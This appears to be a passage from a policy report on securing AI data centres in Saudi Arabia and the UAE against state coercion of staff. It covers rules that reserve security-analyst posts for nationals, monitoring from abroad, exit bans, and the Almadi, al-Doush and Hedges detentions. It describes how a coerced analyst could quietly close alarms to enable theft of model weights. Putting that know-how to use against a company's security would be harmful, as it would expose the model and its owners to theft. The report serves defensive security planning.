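If an administrator at the site starts copying a very large file at night, the software records it and raises an alarm. An analyst then decides whether the alarm is false, as most are, or whether to wake someone up. The rest of the response, including the investigation and the call to the customer, depends on that decision.

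A government that controlled the administrator could still be caught by the security analyst who reviews alarms. Controlling the analyst too would make stealing the model much easier. The analyst wouldn't have to touch the model, only close one alarm among hundreds, which would later look like an ordinary mistake. Analysts also know which parts of the system produce no alarms, and could reveal this in conversation without leaving a trace on a computer.

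This is why a rule covering 12 security analysts matters more than a quota covering 40 engineers. The operator can have security staff check the engineers' work, but it has to rely on the security staff to check their own.

Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 40-hour weeks once holidays are included. A team of 12 analysts can therefore keep only two on duty at a time. Someone who wanted an alarm ignored at night would have to pressure both of them, or just one if they divide the alarms between them.

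Saudi rules require the security department to be independent of the IT department, and the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Guide to Essential Cybersecurity Controls (ECC) Implementation* (2026) makes it responsible for all cybersecurity monitoring. This is sound practice, because administrators shouldn't investigate themselves. But it also concentrates monitoring in a department where the law reserves every post for Saudi citizens.

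The government can also find out who they are. Under the same guide, a company should have a list of everyone who does cybersecurity-related work, with their names, contracts, job roles and qualifications. The cloud guide calls for reports on the vetting of people with access to the systems, and says providers should consider privacy when handling those reports. The agency can check compliance through on-site audits, and its assessors may ask for further evidence. Regulators elsewhere collect similar lists, and there is no public evidence that a Saudi security service has used one to choose a target. Still, a service with access to these lists would know which dozen people to approach, and it might learn from a thorough vetting report who had debts.

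Companies often pay an outside center to monitor their systems, so the people who do this work may not be at the site. In March 2025, the agency licensed six Saudi companies to run such centers, according to Saudi Gazette (2025). They include subsidiaries of the telecommunications company STC and the oil company Aramco, both of which the state controls. Operators of critical infrastructure must use an approved center. The private-sector controls extend this requirement to large companies that don't run critical infrastructure, which would cover most privately owned AI sites with only foreign customers.

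That requirement may matter more for such a site than the staffing rule. Even if an operator filled every post the law leaves open with people it has known for years, an outside company would still receive security data about the operator's systems. Logs show who logs in, from where, and when the defenders notice something, though they don't contain model weights.

The companies must also report incidents to the agency. If an operator discovered that a Saudi official had pressured an analyst into ignoring a theft, it would have to report the theft to another part of the same government. If the analyst had refused, the operator could probably keep the approach to itself, because the Essential Controls define an incident as an event that has harmed cybersecurity. This gives employees a better reason to tell the company about such approaches early.

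As in the UAE, foreigners on site are subject to the same police as citizens, so replacing some of the 12 with expatriates wouldn't solve the problem. Only analysts outside the country are beyond the reach of those police, so the staffing rule does the most damage if it also keeps those analysts from monitoring the site.

### Saudi Arabia's reasons

A security analyst at a cloud provider can see which ministries have weak systems and which attacks succeeded, and a foreign analyst's home government may want this information. Saudi officials have reason to take this risk seriously, because an attack in 2012 wiped the data from about 30,000 computers at Aramco. Zawya's *Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority issues new controls for cloud services* reports that when the authority issued the first Cloud Controls in 2020, it stressed that following them would protect national security and critical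 infrastructure. The United States does much the same for its own data, and Amazon staffs the cloud regions it built for U.S. government work with U.S. citizens.

An early draft of the Cloud Controls went further. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia's Draft Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*, it would have barred providers from obeying foreign laws that conflicted with their Saudi duties on cybersecurity and data, and required them to report every year on their ability to decrypt customers' data. Neither provision is in the 2024 version, but the draft shows that the Saudi authorities had almost the same worry as an American AI company has now, that the people running the machines will answer to a foreign government.

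This is a convincing reason to hire Saudis to protect a ministry's records, but a much less convincing one when the asset is an American company's model. An all-Saudi team might make it harder for a third country to get someone into the building, but it does nothing to protect the model from Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi government had no reason to design the rule for that purpose.

The rule may also be meant partly to create jobs for Saudis. The official explanation for extending it to all posts in 2024 is "Cybersecurity enhancement", while Clyde & Co connects the change with the wider policy of hiring nationals. Both explanations could easily be true, and foreign companies will find it harder to negotiate away a rule that creates jobs as well as serving security.

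### Watching from abroad

The obvious answer for a foreign operator is to accept the Saudi analysts and have a second team watch the same alarms from another country. Someone in Seattle can then reopen an alarm that someone in Riyadh closed without a good reason. The second team doesn't need to be large. Knowing about it may also help the Saudi analysts, because an analyst under pressure could truthfully tell an official that ignoring the alarm wouldn't work.

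Whether Saudi law allows this depends on who does the monitoring. The earlier Cloud Controls required providers to keep their monitoring and support systems inside the Kingdom. The agency deleted that requirement in 2024 and told companies to consult the National Data Management Office, part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, before taking any action on where data is kept. Clyde & Co expected further rules on hosting government data.

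The Essential Controls still restrict outsourcing. A managed center that monitors a company's systems remotely must be entirely in Saudi Arabia. This rule might also cover an American parent company, because the Controls define a third party as any entity that provides goods or services under a contract. If a Saudi subsidiary owns the data center and pays its parent for security monitoring, the parent looks like a third party. A company that monitors its own site with its own employees has a better case that the restriction does not apply.

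The AI company that rents the machines is probably in the best position to do the monitoring from abroad. It can collect records from its own software and send them to its home country, and it isn't selling a monitoring service to anyone in Saudi Arabia. The duty to isolate government customers also helps, because records from the AI company's part of the site shouldn't contain a ministry's data.

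The site has to send a copy of its records out of the building automatically, before anyone there can edit them. If the local team chooses what to forward, a coerced analyst can control what the foreign team sees. Sending everything is expensive at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the operator would have to decide in advance which records matter most. Large outbound transfers, changes to access rights and the use of encryption keys would be sensible places to start.

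Some of the Saudi requirements would help a foreign customer. The Cloud Controls require a provider to get the customer's approval before touching anything that belongs to it, to keep protected records of what the provider's staff do in the customer's part of the system, and to report in real time any incident that may affect the customer. The first two are optional where the data is only public, and none of the three binds a provider outside the controls' scope, but an AI company could write them all into its contract. The Essential Controls also require someone outside the security department to audit the department's work. They don't specify the auditor's nationality, so the operator could try to bring in a foreign firm.

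On a privately owned site, a foreign operator could also try to reduce the number of reserved posts by keeping government customers out. This wouldn't work with Humain as the landlord, and it would mean giving up what may be the most dependable customers in the country.

Remote monitoring is still the most useful of these measures, because the person watching for theft is someone the Saudi police can't detain. It is weaker against physical intrusion. An analyst in Seattle who sees a server cabinet open in the middle of the night has to ask someone in the building to look, normally a Saudi guard. The operator could keep one of its own foreign engineers on site to check, but the Saudi government can cancel that engineer's residence permit.

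## Residence permits and exit bans

If a Gulf government cancels an engineer's residence permit, the engineer is sent home and can tell their employer what happened. The government can also stop a person from leaving. An official who wants something from a worker can threaten either one, but the two threats work differently, and each hurts a poorly paid technician differently from a senior engineer.

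### Who can end a foreigner's right to stay

Under the sponsorship system, or kafala, a foreigner's right to live in the country depends on an employer or another sponsor. When a technician moves to Abu Dhabi, the employer first gets a work permit from the labor ministry. The immigration authority then runs its own checks, takes fingerprints and issues a residence permit, usually for two years. When the job ends, the employer cancels both permits. The technician then has a limited time to find a new sponsor or leave before fines of AED 50 (about $14) a day begin.

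Saudi Arabia and Qatar work in much the same way, with different deadlines:

| Country | Time to find a new sponsor or leave | Changing jobs | Leaving the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About one to six months, depending on the permit and the person's skills | No consent from the employer if the worker serves notice | No exit permit |
| Saudi Arabia | Usually 60 days | No consent after the first year, with notice | The worker applies online for an exit visa and the employer gets a notice |
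| Qatar | Up to 90 days | No consent, with one or two months' notice | No exit permit for most workers |

These rules are looser than they were ten years ago. Until March 2021, a foreign worker in Saudi Arabia needed the employer's consent to change jobs or travel abroad. Qatar dropped exit permits for most private-sector workers in 2018 and the consent rule for job changes in 2020. But Qatar's 2018 law still lets an employer require exit permits for up to 5% of its staff if the nature of their work justifies it. At a data center, those would probably be the people with the most access. A worker whose employer refuses permission can appeal to a grievance committee, which must decide within three working days.

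Saudi employers still apply for their foreign workers' permits and pay to renew them, and a worker who walks out of a job still has about two months to find another sponsor or leave the country. In October 2025, news outlets in several countries reported that Saudi Arabia had abolished kafala, but they were mostly describing changes made in 2021.

The reforms reduced employers' power but not the government's. The UAE's law on entry and residence allows the immigration authority to deport a foreigner with a valid permit on grounds as broad as public security or the public interest. At a state-owned company like Humain, the employer and the government are hard to separate. The same is true in several Emirati free zones, where the zone authority, a public body, formally sponsors everyone who works there.

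Well-paid staff can avoid depending on an employer for residency. The UAE offers a ten-year "golden visa" and a five-year "green visa" whose holders sponsor themselves, and Saudi Arabia sells a similar "premium residency". A senior engineer with a golden visa can quit a job at Khazna without having to leave the country. This protects the engineer from a vindictive boss, but the government can still cancel the visa.

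### Cancellations and deportations during the Iran war

The UAE probably canceled some golden visas this spring, but nobody has published a reliable number. In late March, the Persian-language outlet Iran International published accounts from Iranian residents who had traveled abroad after the war began and found their permits void. One man lost a ten-year visa while he was in India with his family, according to IMI Daily's *Reports Allege UAE Revoking Iranian Residents’ Golden Visas*. The Emirati Foreign Ministry called the reports "inaccurate" (Arab News, *Reports of changes to residency status of Iranians in the UAE ‘inaccurate’*, 2026). Iran's judiciary said it had revoked the permits of 1,200 Emiratis in retaliation, and the UAE did not immediately comment (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran revokes residency permits for UAE citizens in a tit-for-tat*). Iran was firing missiles at the UAE at the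 time, so its statement is weak evidence that the UAE canceled visas.

There is better evidence that the UAE deported Pakistani Shia Muslims. For Reuters, Sayeed and Bukhari (2026) reviewed immigration documents, visa records and flight details for 103 people who said they were among the deported, and interviewed 24 of them. More than 100 had returned to one cluster of villages without jobs, luggage or access to their savings, and the total number deported may run to thousands. Equidem, a labor rights organization, reports in its statement *United Arab Emirates* that workers also described being detained and deported without individual evidence against them, a meaningful explanation or due process. Some had worked for multinational companies or their suppliers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so that connection did not protect them.

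The religious motive is an inference from who had to leave and what they reported, but there is a precedent. Human Rights Watch (2021) documented ten Pakistani Shia residents whom the UAE secretly detained without charge. The UAE held six of them for between three weeks and five months before deporting them in October and November 2020. The other four were still missing in June 2021. The ten included managers, heads of small businesses, drivers and laborers, and one had lived in the country for more than 40 years.

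*Mass Deportation of Pakistani Migrant Workers from the UAE* (Coalition on Labor Justice for Migrants in the Gulf, 2026) argues that the deportations show the need to abolish kafala. Abolition would help workers with bad employers, but it would not have stopped these deportations, because the state carried them out. If the Iranian accounts are true, people without an employer as sponsor also lost their permits.

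No one has reported that an official offered any of these people a way to stay in exchange for a favor, so the deportations are not coercion in the sense that matters for a data center. But they make the threat believable, because a technician in Abu Dhabi who hears that his permit could be canceled next week will probably know of someone who lost theirs.

### Who can stop a person from leaving

An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving the country. In the UAE, prosecutors can impose one during a criminal investigation, and courts can do so while a case is open. A private creditor can also ask a civil judge to ban someone who owes at least AED 10,000 (about $2,700), if there is serious reason to fear that the debtor will flee. Saudi judges have long been able to ban debtors who ignore an order to pay. In Qatar, foreign executives have spent long periods under bans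 because of business disputes.

An exit ban over debt is the easiest kind to get lifted. The debtor can challenge it before the judge, pay the debt, or find a guarantor. The American and British governments warn travelers about debts and bounced checks because they can lead to bans. Many people learn of a ban only at passport control. Dubai's police and Abu Dhabi's courts run online services where residents can check for some kinds of cases against them, but a clean result doesn't rule out a ban that a security agency has requested.

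The rules for security cases are much vaguer. Saudi Arabia's law on travel documents, which covers citizens, allows a travel ban only by a court judgment or by a security decision that states specific reasons and a fixed period. The authorities must notify the person within a week. In practice, bans often follow a prison sentence. Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi human rights defender, received ten years in prison and a ten-year travel ban. Amnesty International reports that the prison held him for two years beyond his sentence, and that the ban now separates him from his family abroad.

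A foreigner can lose the right to stay and the right to leave at the same time. Suppose a technician loses his job and misses payments on an AED 15,000 loan, and the bank gets an exit ban against him. Once his grace period for staying in the country ends, he can't legally work to repay the loan, and he can't go home until it is repaid. An official who offered to resolve both problems would have a lot of leverage over him without making a threat.

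Debts can also lead to prison. In early December 2026, the UAE freed two British men after 18 years in detention (ABC News, *2 British men detained in the UAE for 18 years released*, 2026). They had served a ten-year sentence for fraud, which the authorities then extended by another 20 years, according to Alves (*Libertados dois britânicos detidos há 18 anos nos Emirados Árabes Unidos*, 2026). A UN group had called the detentions arbitrary, and the release came after the British government intervened. Few technicians will face a fraud case on that scale, but the men's British nationality evidently did not secure them a quick release.

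### Saad Almadi

Saad Almadi is a retired project manager from Florida with American and Saudi citizenship. On November 21, 2021, he flew to Riyadh for a two-week family visit, and Saudi officers arrested him at the airport because of tweets he had posted over the previous seven years. MENA Rights Group's *Saudi-American citizen sentenced again to 3 years in prison* reports that the evidence included 14 tweets, some about corruption and one about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The charges included supporting terrorist ideology and seeking to destabilize society. Almadi denied the terrorism charges and told the court that he had confessed under torture, including sleep deprivation.

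In October 2022, the court sentenced him to 16 years in prison, followed by a 16-year travel ban. An appeal court raised both to 19 years. Saudi Arabia released him on March 20, 2023. According to DW, his son said that the authorities had dropped all charges but that the travel ban remained. DW noted that neither government had confirmed this.

The part of Almadi's case most relevant to a data center came after his release. *Saudi Arabia presses Florida man to give up U.S. citizenship* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), an Associated Press report, gives his son's account. For months, Almadi received threatening calls from men his son believed were intelligence police. In November 2024 they summoned him to a villa in Riyadh and promised to lift the ban if he renounced his American citizenship. He signed a document and tried to hand in his passport at the U.S. embassy.

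If the account is accurate, the agents offered permission to leave in return for a specific act, just as someone would use an exit ban to coerce an insider. The Saudi embassy in Washington acknowledged the AP's questions about the allegations but did not answer them. The Saudi government generally defends such measures as part of a campaign against corruption, terrorism and other security threats.

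Some evidence supports the son's story. The U.S. State Department said Almadi was still a citizen because renunciation must be voluntary and follow a legal process, and that had not happened. Abdullah Alaoudh of the Middle East Democracy Center, a human rights group in Washington, knew of three other people with both citizenships who reported similar pressure. He said they were not activists or vocal critics. This makes the cases more relevant to ordinary employees, though all the evidence comes from the people affected and their advocates.

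Almadi's case also differs in important ways from one involving a data center engineer. Saudi Arabia doesn't recognize dual citizenship, so its officials could treat Almadi as a Saudi, which they could not do to an engineer who is only American. The agents also reportedly wanted a signature, which Almadi could provide in an afternoon. Someone who wanted model weights would need an engineer to go back to work, keep quiet and do something difficult without colleagues noticing.

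In September 2025, a court sentenced Almadi again, this time under the cybercrime law. It gave him three years in prison, which he did not have to serve because of his age, and a three-year travel ban counted from his release in 2023. He had already been banned from travel for two and a half years, and for most of that time it was unclear whether the 19-year sentence was still in force or the ban had no conviction behind it.

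He flew home in November 2025, two days after President Trump received the Saudi crown prince at the White House. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia allows US citizen Saad Almadi to return home* reports that the kingdom let him leave before the ban was due to expire in March 2026. It gives the original length of the ban as 30 years, but the other accounts say 19. His son credited Trump and the American passport, according to CBS News' *Florida retiree detained in Saudi Arabia over social media posts*, though the US government's exact role is unclear.

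Almadi spent 16 months in prison and then 32 months under the exit ban, during which someone allegedly made him an offer. An employer who considers employees safe once the police release them would have overlooked the risk to him during those 32 months.

### Ahmed al-Doush

Ahmed al-Doush, a British citizen, was a senior business analyst at Bank of America. On August 31, 2024, Saudi officers arrested him at Riyadh airport on his way home from a visit with his pregnant wife and their three children. For the next 78 days his family heard nothing from him, and British diplomats could not see him. Most of these details come from Amnesty International's *Release Arbitrarily Detained British National* (2026), which is part of a campaign for his release and relies heavily on what he has told his family.

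Interrogators questioned al-Doush at length without a lawyer and, he says, forced him to sign a statement before he knew the charges. He got a court-appointed lawyer at his first hearing in January 2025. The judge referred to false and damaging posts about the kingdom and to a relationship with someone who threatened national security. Al-Doush's X account had 37 followers and four posts. He says the person the judge meant is a Saudi critic in exile whom he knows only as the father of an acquaintance.

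The court sentenced Ahmed Al-Doush to ten years in May 2025. An appeal in June reduced the sentence to eight years, and a final decision in April 2026 reduced it to five. Pramanick (2026), in *Why Is British National Ahmed Al-Doush Jailed In Saudi Arabia?*, reported that he was still in prison at the end of July. If the sentence runs from his arrest, it will end in August 2029.

In response to the accusations, the Saudi government told the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention that it had evidence of terrorist crimes, including supporting terrorist ideology, meeting its followers, and promoting it online. The group called the detention arbitrary, finding that Saudi Arabia had not detailed or substantiated these claims. *Haydee Dijkstal and Simon Ridding secure UN decision* (2026), published by his lawyers' chambers, 33 Bedford Row, adds that the group concluded "no trial should have taken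 place". Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025* reports that the Saudi authorities have withheld the court documents from his family and from British consular officials. Without those documents, outsiders can't fully test either side's case.

Nothing published suggests that the arrest had anything to do with Bank of America, or that anyone asked him for the bank's data. But his job at one of the largest American banks did not get him a lawyer or a phone call. When calls began, prison officials told him only to check in with his family and threatened to punish him if he talked about his case or health. His family says officials cut off contact for almost three weeks because he had spoken English to his children. An engineer detained under these conditions could not have warned an employer that someone had demanded a password.

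If an administrator disappears at an airport, his employer can cancel his accounts the same day, and he is then of little use for stealing a model beyond what he remembers. Someone under an exit ban still comes to work with a valid badge, and the employer may never learn of the ban. A ban therefore suits coercing an insider better than prison does. A demand can also come during detention itself, as it did for Matthew Hedges, a British academic whom the UAE detained in 2018.

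Arrests of visitors like al-Doush are rare. Amnesty International and the Saudi rights group ALQST documented eight cases between July 2022 and late 2025 in which Saudi Arabia detained a visitor over social media posts. The kingdom receives millions of visitors every year. There are surely cases that neither group knows about, but an engineer's chance of arrest on any one trip is very small.

### Arrests for filming the strikes

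The war made it much easier to break the law by accident. Gulf governments banned filming or sharing footage of Iranian attacks, and they arrested more than 1,000 people in a crackdown on information about the conflict, according to an Amnesty International count cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). SMEX's *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) reports that Qatar alone arrested 313 people of various nationalities. Amnesty says some of the arrests in the region were for expressing sympathy with Iran, but many were only for videos of interceptions or damage.

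The Irish Times' *British tourist among 20 charged in Dubai over videos* (2026) reports that by mid-March the UAE had charged 20 people under its cybercrime law, including a 60-year-old British man who was apparently a tourist. A campaign group said the UAE was holding as many as 70 Britons. The British Foreign Office spoke only of a "small number", and Coast FM's *As many as 70 Brits detained in UAE over Iran war images* reports that five were getting consular help. Both figures could be right, because not everyone asks the embassy for help, but the higher one is the campaign group's claim.

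These laws matter to data centers because Iran has attacked them. After a drone strike, a technician would naturally photograph a broken cooling unit and send the picture to an engineer in Seattle. That could be a crime under a broad reading of the laws, although there is no known case of an arrest for it. An official who wanted leverage over the technician could search his phone and then offer to overlook the photograph. A company can avoid the problem by getting written permission in advance for damage reports and sending them through one approved channel.

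### A technician and a senior engineer

A Pakistani cooling technician employed by a subcontractor and an American engineer who manages the cluster's software for one of its operators might work in the same Abu Dhabi data center. Both would live in the UAE on permits that the government can cancel.

Expulsion would do the technician severe financial harm. He may have borrowed money to pay a recruiter, his family lives on what he sends home, his savings could be stuck in an Emirati bank, and he would earn far less at home. The American would lose a good salary and a house, and any children would have to change schools, but the company could give her much the same job in Texas. A threat to expel her is therefore weak, and if it were carried out, she would return to the company's headquarters angry and able to report what she had seen.

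Expelled workers talk much more freely than those still in the Gulf. The 24 people whom Sayeed and Bukhari interviewed were back in Pakistan, out of reach of the Emirati police. In April, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty spoke to 15 migrant workers and community leaders in four Gulf states, and many were afraid to raise problems with journalists or human rights groups even anonymously. A technician under threat would probably stay silent until he was home, and by then the American company that rents the machines might not know he had ever worked there. The company could ask its landlord for a list of contractors' staff who leave, and call them a few weeks later.

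An exit ban reverses some of this by removing the American's best protection, her ability to leave. She has far more useful access than the technician, so an official has more reason to coerce her. But her employer has lawyers and can call the State Department, and the UAE needs American chips. Almadi's case suggests that this kind of help works slowly. He had an American passport and a son who campaigned for him full time in Washington, and he still waited four years. The technician's case might never become a diplomatic issue, so banning him would have few consequences for the UAE.

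The war has also made leaving harder for people who are free to go. According to EY, the UAE waived overstay fines for people stranded by closed airspace, then gave them from June 10 to July 9 to fix their papers or leave. Arab News' *US embassy tells staff permission needed to use Saudi airports* (2026) reported that in October, after fatal missile attacks, the American embassy in Saudi Arabia told its staff to get permission before using the airports in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam. An operator that plans to fly a threatened employee out the same night may not have a flight available.

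Employers can unintentionally make the threat of expulsion worse. If a technician reports that an official has approached him, a nervous subcontractor may fire him as a security risk. His permit ends with his job, so the subcontractor has then carried out the official's threat, and the technician's colleagues will learn to keep quiet. It would be better for the subcontractor to remove his access but keep paying him and maintain his permit while finding him work elsewhere. An American tenant would have to require this in its contract with the landlord, because the tenant doesn't sponsor the technician.

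## Matthew Hedges: an attempt to recruit a detainee

Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student whom the UAE detained in 2018, says his interrogators wanted him to steal documents from the British Foreign Office. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the UAE denies mistreating him and maintains that he was a spy. Hedges has described in some detail how officials pressured him in a cell, and officials could pressure a data center engineer in much the same way.

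### From a research trip to a life sentence

Hedges was writing a thesis at Durham University on the UAE's national security strategy. He had previously worked in the country's defense and security sector, and his mother lived in Dubai. In *An Ally Held Me as a Spy*, an essay for The Atlantic, Hedges (2019) writes that the university's outside risk assessors found nothing sensitive in his plans and cleared him to travel.

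They may have been too relaxed about it. In MERIP's *Scholars, Spies and the Gulf Military Industrial Complex* (2019), a colleague recalls that Hedges emailed on April 26 to say he had arranged two meetings at the UAE offices of a big American defense contractor. One was with the person in charge of agreements that pass American technology to Emirati firms. The colleague adds that most information about a country's weapons systems is freely available online.

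On May 5, about a dozen security officers surrounded Hedges at passport control in Dubai airport as he was leaving for home. They blindfolded him and drove him to Abu Dhabi. His mother, who had come to see him off, saw the arrest. Hedges says an interrogator later told him they had planned to arrest him after immigration, where she would not have seen it.

Hedges says officers interrogated him every day for six weeks without a lawyer, sometimes for 15 hours at a time. He then signed a statement in Arabic, which he doesn't speak or read, saying he belonged to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. A British consular official first saw him on June 18, for about five minutes, with guards and the prosecutor in the room. His wife, Daniela Tejada, had 45 supervised minutes with him in late July.

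The public prosecutor announced on October 16 that Hedges was charged with spying for a foreign state, after the court had held two hearings. Tejada told Human Rights Watch that her husband had five days' notice of the trial and first had access to a lawyer on October 10. She had approached more than 20 lawyers, who all declined because they lacked the information or the time to prepare. The court sentenced Hedges to life in prison on November 21, and the UAE's president pardoned him on November 26.

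### The request for Foreign Office documents

Hedges spoke publicly about the request soon after he got home. In an interview reported in the Irish Times' *British student says UAE asked him to spy on Britain*, he said officials had offered to be lenient if he spied on Britain for them. He said they also threatened to send him to a military base abroad, where he would be beaten and tortured. When they demanded Foreign Office documents, he had a panic attack because he had no idea how to get them. In the BBC's *Matthew Hedges*, he said they wanted him to be a double agent inside the Foreign Office.

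These accounts agree on the main point, but they all come from Hedges. In his essay, he describes the request in one sentence and says it happened once, so it may not have been a sustained effort to recruit him. It could also have been a trap. As a student, Hedges had no access to the Foreign Office's files, so if he had agreed to get some, interrogators who already suspected him would have taken it as proof that he worked for the British government.

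Isolation made the interrogators' demand more powerful, whether or not they intended it to. Hedges could not ask a lawyer whether the threats were realistic or a diplomat whether anyone was trying to get him out. He made two short calls to his mother in those six weeks and, under duress, falsely told her that he was well.

Hedges also had no charge and no release date, so he could not decide to wait out a known sentence, as someone facing two years could. He says his interrogators talked about life imprisonment, and in JURIST's *UK Academic Matthew Hedges on Espionage Charges, Imprisonment in Dubai* he says they threatened to move him to a secret prison in Yemen or Eritrea. He also says he could hear other people being tortured.

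The interrogators then suggested several times that the matter would end quickly if Hedges "came clean". He signed the confession and got his few minutes with the consular official, but the UAE held him for another five months and used the confession against him in court. It is worth telling engineers before they move to the Gulf that an interrogator who promises a quick release may not be able to deliver it, and may not intend to.

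The weakest part of the offer was that Hedges would have had to carry it out in Britain, where he could have gone to the police. The Emiratis would still have had his signed confession, his mother lived in Dubai, and he says they had threatened his family, but there is no evidence of how they planned to hold him to a deal.

The offer that Hedges describes would in one respect work better on a data center worker than on him, because her task would be in the host state. Officials could release an engineer from a cell in Abu Dhabi, send her back to work across town, and detain her again the next day. They would not have to let her leave the country before she had done what they wanted.

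### The UAE's reply

The Emirati government answered the allegations at length in 2018. A foreign ministry review that October, which Gulf News published as *UAE statement on welfare of British National Matthew Hedges*, found that Hedges had received constant medical and psychological care and that relatives and embassy staff had seen him several times.

The day after the verdict, the ministry's head of legal affairs, Abdullah Al Naqbi, gave a fuller defense in Gulf News' *Briton in spying case treated fairly, says UAE official*. He said Hedges had translators during the investigation and the trial, and that nobody had asked him to sign anything he didn't understand. On October 3 the court offered Hedges a lawyer, and he accepted. Three judges met four times, and British diplomats attended the two hearings at which the lawyers argued the case. Al Naqbi said the last session was short because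 the judges only had to announce the verdict and sentence.

When the UAE pardoned Hedges, officials showed journalists a video in which he said he was an MI6 officer who approached people as a student and passed on what they told him. The National's *British spy Matthew Hedges pardoned by UAE government* reports that officials accused him of using two identities, one as a researcher and the other as a businessman, and of looking for information on the ruling families and the UAE's role in the war in Yemen. They also said he had made 27 phone calls in detention. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE statement regarding the status of convicted spy and British national* (2018) cites evidence from his electronic devices, Emirati surveillance, and his own account of his recruitment and training. JURIST's *British citizens allege torture at the hands of UAE authorities* (2022) reports that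 years later the UAE again denied all ill-treatment and said its officials had always treated him with respect.

Some of this is compatible with what Hedges says. He could have made 27 calls in nearly seven months and still been cut off for the first six weeks, when he says the request came. The video is less convincing. Hedges gave his MI6 rank as "captain", but The National notes that MI6 is a civilian agency with no military ranks. Middle East Eye's *Spy charges* reports that parts of the recording were inaudible, nobody could independently verify the subtitles, and the government's spokesman took no questions about the case.

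The head of MI6 said he couldn't understand how the Emiratis had reached their conclusion. This is some evidence that Hedges wasn't an MI6 officer, although an intelligence chief might say the same about a real one. The material from Hedges' devices would be better evidence, but the court heard the case in private, so outsiders can't check it.

| Claim | Support for it | The UAE's position |
|---|---|---|
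| The UAE held him for nearly seven months and announced the charge in October | Court dates and British consular visits | Not in dispute |
| He confessed to working for MI6 | The video and his own account | The confession was true |
| He spent much of the time in solitary confinement | His account, his wife's, and what the Foreign Office knew then | He had medical care, calls and visits |
| He signed a confession he couldn't read | His word | He had translators and understood what he signed |
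| Interrogators threatened to have him tortured abroad | His word | No ill-treatment took place |
| Interrogators asked him for Foreign Office documents | His word, in several interviews | No specific public answer, apparently |

The UAE made its detailed statements before Hedges had publicly described the request for documents, so they don't mention it. Its later denial concerns torture and other ill-treatment, which don't necessarily include asking a prisoner to spy.

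### The complaint against the Foreign Office

Hedges complained about the Foreign Office to Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments. Embassy staff who visited him had noted that his voice shook, that he avoided eye contact and that he mentioned anxiety attacks. In *Foreign Office missed signs of potential torture of British academic*, the Ombudsman found that officials should have recognized these as possible signs of torture and had failed to follow their own guidance. It was judging the Foreign Office, so it did not decide whether the UAE had tortured him. The embassy notes support his claim that he was frightened and unwell, but they can't confirm what anyone had asked him to do.

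The Foreign Office argued that it could not raise mistreatment without Hedges's consent. The ombudsman replied that the guidance allowed it to do so, and that Hedges was in no position to consent or refuse while the people he accused were in the room. Middle East Eye's *UK apologises to Matthew Hedges after watchdog finds Foreign Office 'ignored' signs* adds that the department knew of 75 allegations of torture or mistreatment that British nationals had made against the Emirati justice system between 2010 and 2019. The department had, however, followed its rules on seeking access to Hedges.

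The department apologized on August 31, 2023, and agreed to pay Hedges £1,500. A minister confirmed the date of the apology in Parallel Parliament's *Matthew Hedges* (2023). Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee called the case a "stinging indictment" of the department's approach to arbitrary detention, according to REDRESS's *Jagtar Singh Johal*.

Hedges has also complained that, while he was on bail, a member of staff at the embassy asked him why he had confessed. It's a natural question, but he heard it as blame. A company's security department could easily make the same mistake with an employee who reports that she gave an official her password.

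Hedges has had little success in holding Emirati officials responsible. He sued four of them at London's High Court in 2021, according to Dawn's *British academic sues UAE officials for assault, torture and false imprisonment* (2021). Carter-Ruck (2024), a London law firm, announced in February that his claim and that of Ali Issa Ahmad, another Briton who says the UAE tortured him, had ended by agreement. The officials had invoked the immunity that British law gives foreign officials in civil cases.

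The two men also filed criminal complaints against Ahmed Nasser al-Raisi, the inspector general of the UAE's interior ministry, who became president of Interpol in 2021. Saheb Ettaba and Daudin (2022) report in *France opens torture case against Interpol's UAE president* that a French investigating magistrate took up the case in May 2022. The New Arab's *France opens torture case against Interpol's Emirati head Ahmed Nasser al-Raisi* mentions further legal action in Norway, Sweden and Turkey. When al-Raisi came to Glasgow in November 2024, Scottish police declined to investigate him, according to ICIJ's *Scottish authorities will not investigate Emirati Interpol president, police say* (2024). The French inquiry has had no public outcome so far.

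An official who threatened an engineer in Abu Dhabi would therefore have little to fear from a British civil court. A foreign criminal case might make travel awkward for him, but that matters more to the head of an international organization than to an unidentified interrogator.

### Why the pardon came so quickly

The UAE convicted Hedges on a Wednesday and pardoned him the following Monday. British pressure surely contributed to the pardon, since the prime minister and the foreign secretary had both taken up his case. But the pressure had started long before that week. The Foreign Office says it asked for access to him more than 50 times at official level and 23 times at ministerial level. By the end of August, this had produced two consular visits totaling about 35 minutes.

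His family had also spent months on quiet diplomacy. Scholars at Risk, a network that defends academics, reports that the family went public only after the hearing on October 10. He was free less than seven weeks later. Publicity probably helped, although the trial was already under way and would have forced both governments to deal with the case anyway.

The UAE says it could have settled the matter in the summer, but was delayed because the Foreign Office did not give strong enough high-level assurances that Hedges wasn't a spy. Britain might give a different account. Still, an American AI company could easily prepare for such a demand by agreeing with the State Department in advance who would vouch for a detained engineer and describe her job.

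National Day, on December 2, may also have contributed to Hedges's pardon. The UAE's rulers customarily pardon prisoners before the holiday, and Hedges was formally one of them. A recent case suggests that a fast pardon doesn't require British pressure. The UAE had held the Egyptian poet Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi since January 2025 over statements he posted online. A court sentenced him to ten years on August 27, 2026, and he received a presidential pardon about a week later, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon* (2026). Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the government may prefer to convict detainees before pardoning them. In 2023 Hedges said he still had a criminal record for espionage.

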